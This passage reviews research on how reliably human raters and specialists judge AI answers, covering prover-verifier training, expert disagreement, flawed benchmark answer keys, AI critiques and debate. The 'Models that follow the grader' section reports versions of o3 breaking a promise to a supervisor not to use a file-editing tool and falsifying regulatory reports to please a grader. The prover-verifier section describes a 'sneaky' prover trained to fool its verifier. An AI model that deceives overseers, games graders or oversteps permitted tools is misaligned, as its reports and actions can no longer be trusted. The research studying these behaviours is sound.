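Training on correctness instead of human ratings removes the incentive to please raters, but it can make answers harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Before the model had this training, people given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

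This differs from the result of Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on correctness misled raters much less. The two experiments are hard to compare because the tasks, models and amounts of training differed. Both results fit the view that training a model only on correctness does not reward it for good explanations. Its explanations may fail to persuade anyone, as in the reading task, or become impossible to follow, as in the mathematics problems.

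Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by adding a much smaller model that had to check them. Each round of training had three steps:

1. They trained the small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the large model, the prover, to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, the reward favoured correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it favoured incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.
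3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and began the next round.

The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. In ordinary preference training, a model that finds a convincing kind of mistake is rewarded for it. Here, the verifier is trained in the next round on examples of that mistake, labelled as wrong. The researchers wanted a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could produce. They proved that, in an idealised version of the game, such a verifier and prover correspond to a stable outcome, but the proof doesn't guarantee that real training will reach it.

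Sneaky solutions became much subtler. An early one, to a problem about a lemonade stall, discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's motives. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates who wanted to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covered 400 square feet per gallon. Its only mistake was to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to an answer of four gallons instead of three.

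In the main human study, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments of solutions from different stages of training. Raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct. They were less often correct than those of the model trained only for the right answer, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a "legibility tax". The researchers suggest that a second model could avoid some of this loss by turning the first model's working into a readable explanation.

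Raters also became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, which suggests mistakes that fool a small model also tend to fool people. The evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could also explain the decline.

The method also depends on the verifier's size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions. Most importantly, the verifier needs an answer key to learn from. Grade-school mathematics has one, and most adults could solve the problems themselves given a few minutes instead of 45 seconds. The researchers did not test whether training on questions with known answers would also make solutions readable when nobody knows the answer.

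### Models that follow the grader

The mechanisms so far don't require a model to know anything about its raters, but a model could also learn what a grader is and work out what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training encourages this. Its models learned from automated graders, so the study is about the tendency to please graders in general, not how that tendency affects people.

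A model that follows the grader's preferences behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The researchers swapped these preferences in the other copy's documents. If each copy does what the grader in its documents prefers, the model is following the grader.

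They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its assignment only by using it.

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
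| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents. By default, it seems to have acted as if the grader cared only about finishing the task, and it became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

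The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

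Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. The method identified the right target in most cases, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. The documents might also have affected the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The researchers examined several other explanations for the trend in o3, such as better recall of the documents in later versions, and found none that accounted for it.

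A model that follows the grader would have a more flexible way of misleading human raters than the model in the selection example, which can only produce more of what earlier raters approved. It could adapt its answers to new raters without further training if it had some idea of what they would check. Højmark and colleagues expect such models to prefer what looks correct to what is correct when the grader is flawed, but no person judged an answer in their experiments. Researchers could use their method to test this prediction by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what human raters check, then measuring which mistakes real raters miss.

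## How well specialists judge AI answers in their own field

If raters approve wrong answers because they lack knowledge, developers could hire specialists instead. But specialists also make mistakes on hard questions, and those who took GPQA got only 65% right in their own fields. The easiest way to check specialists' judgments is to see whether they agree with one another, but they can agree and all be wrong. Researchers have therefore also planted errors for raters to find and audited the answer keys that specialists write.

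### Agreement on factual claims

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two specialists give opposite verdicts on the same claim in chatbots' answers about politics and current events. When they do, at least one of them is wrong. The researchers work at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems with the help of specialists. Raters with fact-checking experience saw the user's question, the full answer and its date, and checked about 300 claims against outside sources before marking each one true or false.

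The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. For factual claims it was 0.39, which the researchers call moderate. Suppose two raters each call 20 of 100 claims false, roughly the share of false claims in this test. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on 32 claims. An alpha of 0.39 means they disagree on about 20 (0.61 × 32). They agree on the other 80, but both call the claim false in only 10 of those cases, so when one specialist rejects a claim, the other rejects it only about half the time.

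Specialists disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and specialists could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most states" requires. They agreed more on what type of source an answer cited (0.83) and even on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). They judged neutrality using a detailed flowchart, and such shared rules make raters more consistent.

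Wilde and colleagues also built an AI judge to apply the same standard to claims, and it rejected some that the specialists had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these claims and found that 60% were false or had an identifiable problem. For example, one answer included the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

The 60% is a share of the claims on which specialists and the AI judge disagreed, not of all the claims specialists judged. In the other 40% of disagreements, the AI judge had no good reason to object. Even when it did, the specialists weren't necessarily wrong, because they had been instructed to mark ambiguous claims as true. The review suggests that specialists let some inaccuracies through, but it could not reveal errors that both they and the AI judge had missed.

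### Agreement on scientific criticism

Scientists might agree with each other more than political analysts do, at least about whether a criticism of a paper is correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 scientists and 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Each paper had reviews from the journal's human reviewers and from three AI models. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms and gave each paper to a scientist in its subfield, who judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The scientists spent 469 hours on this, about seven minutes per assessment.

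A second scientist independently assessed 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first on correctness 85.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues adjusted this figure for chance using both Cohen's kappa, which gave 0.28 (fair agreement), and Gwet's AC1, which gave 0.82 (almost perfect agreement). The results differ because the two measures estimate chance agreement differently, though both then correct for it in the same way as the accuracy scores in the first section.

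If each scientist calls 89% of criticisms correct, which fits the reported figures, chance agreement is 80% under kappa (0.89² + 0.11²), only a little below the actual agreement of 85.8%. Under AC1, chance agreement is 20% (2 × 0.89 × 0.11), so the same 85.8% looks excellent.

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters agree often, if one verdict is much more common than the other. But kappa is more informative for anyone who needs specialists to catch mistakes. With the same numbers, each scientist rejects 11 criticisms in 100, but both reject the same one only about 4 times, so when one rejects a criticism, the other also rejects it only about a third of the time. The scientists also often disagreed about the criticisms' importance, choosing the same one of three levels 59.9% of the time.

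This much disagreement is not unusual in peer review. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. In both, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The scientists rated the AI reviewers' criticisms as follows, compared with those of the human reviewers they thought best and worst on each paper:

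| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

These figures had no answer key behind them, so "correct" means that a scientist in the subfield thought so. Presentation may also have helped the AI reviewers, which had to back each criticism with quotations and comments and could make at most five per paper. Human reviewers had no such format or limit. Longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and they may have had a similar effect here on ratings of importance and evidence. The scientists still found more mistakes in the AI reviews than in the best human ones.

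The reviews also show how much a single specialist can leave out. On average, only about 26% of a human reviewer's criticisms were similar to one made by another human reviewer of the same paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms didn't appear in any human review, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct. Not all of them were serious, and reviewers may leave out minor faults on purpose, but some were probably faults that every human reviewer had missed.

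### Finding planted errors

Researchers can count the errors raters miss by planting some. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve raters scored 12 videos by themselves, then saw the system's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned raters that the system could be wrong but did not mention planted errors. Raters rated their agreement with each score on a five-point scale and could then revise their own scores.

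The raters disagreed with the system on 44% of the planted errors and on 10% of its correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

Suppose raters with these rates review 1,000 of a system's outputs, of which 100 are wrong. They would flag about 44 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. If developers discarded everything flagged, 56 of the remaining 866 outputs would be wrong. The review would have reduced the share of wrong outputs from 10% to about 6.5%.

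Raters revised their own scores only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% of the time after seeing a correct score. This caution gave them some protection against wrong scores, but it also meant that they made limited use of the system when it was right.

With only 12 raters and 26 planted errors, the rates for different sizes of error are rough. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and agreement among the raters was low (alpha = 0.38) before they saw the system's scores. The researchers excluded planted errors on which the raters had no clear consensus. They counted an error as missed if the rater neither agreed nor disagreed with it, so the 56% of errors that raters missed includes some they may have doubted.

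Dong and colleagues call their raters experts, but required only an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. Each person rated videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and few people have training in all four. One video, on the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained an error that nobody had planted. The video placed DNA copying in the first phase of division, but cells copy their DNA before division begins. The AI system caught the mistake, while all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge it.

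Lack of subject knowledge explains less well why raters missed the planted errors, because the researchers kept only errors that raters could verify from the video itself. The 44% is therefore some evidence of how carefully experienced teachers check an AI system's judgments, but little evidence of how often a biologist would catch errors in biology. To measure that, researchers would have to give specialists flawed answers in their own field and ask them to name the flaw.

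### Errors in specialists' answer keys

Specialists write many of the answer keys that researchers use to score models and other raters, and models are now good enough to expose errors in those keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert in the right specialty about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, but the researchers at first marked several of those wrong. They consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's.

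The physicists had chosen problems from their own research, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain their errors. They recognised the errors when a conflicting answer gave them a reason to look again, which fits Leike's point that people find it easier to confirm a flagged error than to discover one.

The best-known dispute over answer keys concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, drawn partly by a prize fund of $500,000. Only questions that leading models failed went forward, about 13,000 in all. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to improve and select them.

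FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, put the error rate at 18% after its own checks.

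These rates probably exaggerate how often specialists make mistakes, because the selection process favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and give a wrong key for 50. If models solve 80% of the other 950, only 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive too, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. About 21% of the final 240 questions then have a wrong key, although specialists made mistakes on only 5% of their submissions. Careful reviewers could remove many of these, but they would need more than a few minutes per question.

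Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions with the help of specialists and AI models. They kept 668 unchanged and revised 1,143. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not scored, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. They could not settle whether the remaining 689 questions were valid, because specialists disagreed or the questions needed knowledge or sources that the team lacked. On the items whose question or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Because models helped to check and repair the questions, some answers may have moved towards those that models tend to give.

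Physicists at Yale and elsewhere looked more closely at why tests reject models' answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, took questions from four tests on which automatic grading had rejected every answer that GPT-5.6 Sol gave in their trial runs. Doctoral students in physics then decided what had gone wrong:

| Test | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Correct answer that the grader missed | Model's mistake |
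|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics questions | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

By this count, the model was at fault in only 5% of cases. Some answer keys contained simple errors. One HLE question asks for the ratio of two quantities, each of which is 1 minus a cosine. Neither can be negative, but the key gave the ratio as −√2. The model had correctly answered 2 − √2. Other questions left out an assumption, so more than one answer was defensible. The specialists who wrote those questions had been unclear but had not necessarily got the physics wrong.

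The auditors were also specialists judging AI answers, and they had similar trouble agreeing. Two auditors independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%), which then went to a third review. The auditors had also seen an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have made them more willing to side with the model.

Auditing only rejected answers can also raise a model's score but never lower it, because wrong answers that match a wrong key are not reviewed. On two other tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed questions whether or not the model had got them right. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions on one test and 21 of 56 on the other, so starting from rejected answers does not fully explain the high fault rates.

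Errors in the answer key also distort measurements of raters. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and the key on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model is right and the key wrong on 9.5% of questions, while the reverse is true on 4.5%. About two thirds of the answers that the key marks wrong are therefore correct, and a rater who rightly approves them will seem to have a high false positive rate. This matters little for Wen and colleagues' reading task, because the answers were in the passage and the model was often wrong, but far more for current models answering questions at the limits of specialists' knowledge.

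### Confidence outside a specialist's own field

A specialist's own field can be narrow. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 physics problems, so a physicist would be a non-expert on most of the test. People who hire raters may not notice that a qualified physicist can be unqualified to judge a particular physics answer.

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that specialists outside their field can be worse judges than novices. Specialists learn to recognise patterns quickly and have good reason to trust this skill in their own work. But a problem in a neighbouring field may use the same vocabulary and have different causes. The specialist sees a familiar pattern and feels no doubt, so doesn't check, while a novice sees nothing familiar and is more careful. Thinking harder doesn't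 help, because the specialist is reasoning from the wrong model of the problem. Slow feedback and pressure to answer at once make the error more likely to persist.

This claim rests on argument. Mars says the paper has no new empirical results and that an experiment to test the idea is still to come. The older research it cites supports parts of the claim. Some studies found that people who had practised one problem-solving task did worse on a related task than people who had not. Others found that surgeons and internists tended to favour different treatments for identical cases. Philip Tetlock's 20-year study found that experts forecast political and economic events only slightly better than chance, and that the most prominent experts did worse than less famous ones. But poor forecasts of unpredictable events don't show that knowledge of one field harms judgment in another.

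None of these studies tested how specialists judge AI answers. To test Mars's claim directly, researchers could show chemists and equally educated people from unrelated fields the same wrong answers in a neighbouring field such as pharmacology. If Mars is right, the chemists will approve more of these answers, and with more confidence. They might instead do better, because some of what they know about molecules and doses will apply to pharmacology. The teachers who missed the error about DNA don't show which result to expect, since nobody compared them with novices and at least one knew the subject was unfamiliar.

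### When specialist judgment is reliable

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, make the case for specialists. They argue that under certain conditions nothing can replace specialist judgment, and that important tasks in medicine, law, finance and intelligence analysis arguably meet those conditions. They rely mainly on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that an expert's intuition is reliable if two things are true:

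1. The environment is regular enough for people to learn its patterns.
2. The expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

James Shanteau similarly argued in 1992 that experts do best on tasks they can break into parts, with clear standards for checking the result and regular feedback. Goldfarb and colleagues also accept decades of research, beginning with Paul Meehl in 1954, showing that simple rules often outperform clinicians' unstructured judgment. They conclude that specialists should turn their reasoning into explicit standards, which AI judges can apply to far more answers than people could read.

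Their evidence is narrower than their argument. They work at Forum AI, the company behind *NewsBench*, so they have an interest in showing that specialist judgment is valuable. Their AI judges came close to specialists' consensus on the quality of sources and on political neutrality, and did much better on sources than models without the specialists' standards. The tests did not cover factual accuracy, the question on which specialists agreed least in *NewsBench*. Matching the consensus shows that an AI judge can learn the specialists' standard, but not that the standard is right. If AI judges can apply the standard well, specialists may be needed only to set it and settle hard cases.

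Judging AI answers meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better in some fields than in others. Programmers can run code and soon see whether it works, and mathematicians can have a program check a formal proof. But a doctor who approves an AI answer about a rare disease may never learn that it was wrong. Years of treating patients give the doctor feedback about medicine, but not necessarily about the mistakes a model makes.

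The kinds of errors AI answers contain also change from one model to the next. In the selection example in the previous section, training removed the obvious mistakes and left the convincing ones. A specialist who has learned to catch one model's errors may therefore face different ones in the next model, even if the facts of the field are the same.

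## Experiments on improving raters' accuracy

Even specialists miss errors in their own fields, so hiring better raters won't catch every error. Researchers have also tried to get better verdicts from the same people. The simplest method is to ask several raters and accept the majority verdict.

### What a majority vote can add

Suppose five raters judge the same answer. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

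P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Each rater is right | The majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

As the first row shows, voting makes matters worse on questions that mislead most raters.

Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings for each of their 1,918 sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote should have been right about 90% of the time, but it was right only 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix to the paper). This is probably because certain sentences misled most of the people who rated them. For example, if raters were right 90% of the time on 70% of the sentences and 40% of the time on the other 30%, their average accuracy would be 75%, but a majority of five would be right only 79% of the time. With a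 panel of 101, the majority would be right only about 71% of the time, because it would get nearly all of the misleading sentences wrong.

The comparison is rough, since the number of ratings varied and ties counted as "inaccurate". Still, correcting the mistakes most raters share would take information they don't have.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues got additional information from an AI fact-checker, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that they trained to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, pick out verbatim quotes, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

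The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, well ahead of the human majority, but it was much less accurate when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human majority's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

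The gain is small partly because people decided only 15% of the cases. It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result. The method can't correct errors the AI makes confidently, because people have no chance to overrule them. The reported figures imply about 125 such errors.

### Evidence without a verdict

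The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Three of the groups show the main pattern:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
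|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Only showing raters the search results and quotes significantly improved their overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts improved more when the AI was right, but lost most of that gain by following it when it was wrong. Warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent this over-reliance.

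Raters who see quotes must still decide whether the sentence is true. The quotes can help even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion, because its search may still have found the right page. A verdict saves raters from making that decision, but those who accept it have no reason to notice if the quotes contradict it.

By these figures, showing verdicts would work better than showing only evidence if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the sentences. At that accuracy, though, the AI alone would be about as accurate as the people it was helping, so developers would gain little by asking those people to judge.

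One group saw two AI arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than raters without help. Many may have ignored the arguments, because they had twice as much text to read as any other group and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

### Raters with more practice

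The best result came from a follow-up in which 264 people judged doubtful sentences using search results and quotes. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining it with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall. About three quarters of the remaining errors were verdicts the AI had been confident in.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the evidence. The raters who saw it could include people from the earlier experiments, while the unassisted raters they were compared with came from the first experiment and had less practice. In a later round with experienced raters, individual accuracy without help was 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining the raters' majority verdicts with the AI's now gave 90.3% accuracy without evidence and 90.5% with it. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered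 their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but the bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy or stop people from following wrong verdicts.

An aid that helps new raters may be useless or harmful a few months later. Developers can find out only by testing it again, which requires a new answer key.

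### AI critiques

An AI assistant can also point out possible flaws and leave the rater to decide which are real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of stories and articles. Raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight criticisms from a model. In some summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the criticisms and 45% of the time with them.

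Raters given a list of criticisms might accept bad ones. As a check, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of those written with AI help and 73% of those written without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

These raters had the original text and no time limit, although they were told to read only as much as they needed. The model mostly saved them from searching the text for flaws. The experiment provides little evidence about people who could read every word and still not recognise an error.

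McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, then had other contractors review the programs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

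CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, so they mainly helped by removing bad complaints.

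The researchers thought the contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know certain Python libraries. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of lack of effort from those of lack of expertise.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. When it reported a problem in a ChatGPT answer that a first rater had called "flawless", a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique and marked it down substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap doesn't measure how much critiques improved people's accuracy, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to mark down good answers.

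### Debates about a hidden text

A critique can be wrong, and a rater who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the critique either. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each system can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's false claims, so if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy is to tell the truth.

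Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, first tested this with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotes, which software confirmed were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability.

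Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When judges of debates were wrong, the debater on the correct side had often missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When judges of consultancies were wrong, the most common reason was that the expert had hidden the relevant evidence. More skilled experts should therefore make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

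Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges were more accurate after reading debates between AI models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judges, who again could not read the story, were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on a similar set of questions.

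Judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered about two thirds of the questions, raised accuracy to 94%. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones, as Michael and colleagues had predicted.

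Both experiments made the judges non-experts by withholding information from them. The judges could read English as well as the debaters, and a well-chosen quote could settle the question. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. But someone judging a debate about drug interactions may not understand even a genuine quote from a pharmacology paper.

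### Aids for people who lack expertise

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested raters who lacked knowledge rather than access to a document. Its 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language also used in FindTheFlaws. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked the questions directly, it answered three of each person's four correctly.

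Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's direct answers. They were right in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A model that consistently repeated its mistakes would be harder to catch this way.

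Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did significantly better than the others on questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

In a second study, 106 freelancers had more time and could use the web. They read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one without AI. Half received a list of research suggestions from GPT-4, such as looking up the exact meaning of a Lojban word. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so neither group was more accurate than if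 it had accepted every answer.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who finds that one claim in an explanation is true may trust the whole explanation more. Alternatively, the easiest pages to find may have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers. Testing more people without showing them GPT-4's answers would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

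The same researchers re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022. Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people talking to a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the chatbot is right on 60% of the others. Together they score 72% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60), even if the person never catches a mistake by questioning the chatbot. If a newer chatbot also answers the person's 30% correctly, it scores 72% alone, and working together no longer has an advantage.

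Two later studies tested debate on beliefs about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies. Judges in both groups were more accurate after debates, and those with mainstream views benefited more. Their confidence in judgments that stayed wrong rose by 20.0% after consultancies and 9.9% after debates. Many participants already held opinions about the pandemic, so the study partly tested whether debate can overcome an existing belief.

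*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one over three rounds, and each participant judged a single debate. The five experiments involved 507 people. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy experiment it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

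This is the most direct evidence that debate can help people who lack expertise, but it is weaker than the 16-point rise makes it seem. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing. The consultancy group started just above 50%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The debate group's percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and coin tosses would produce at least 53 about one time in 11. When participants answered a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test did not support a real effect. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

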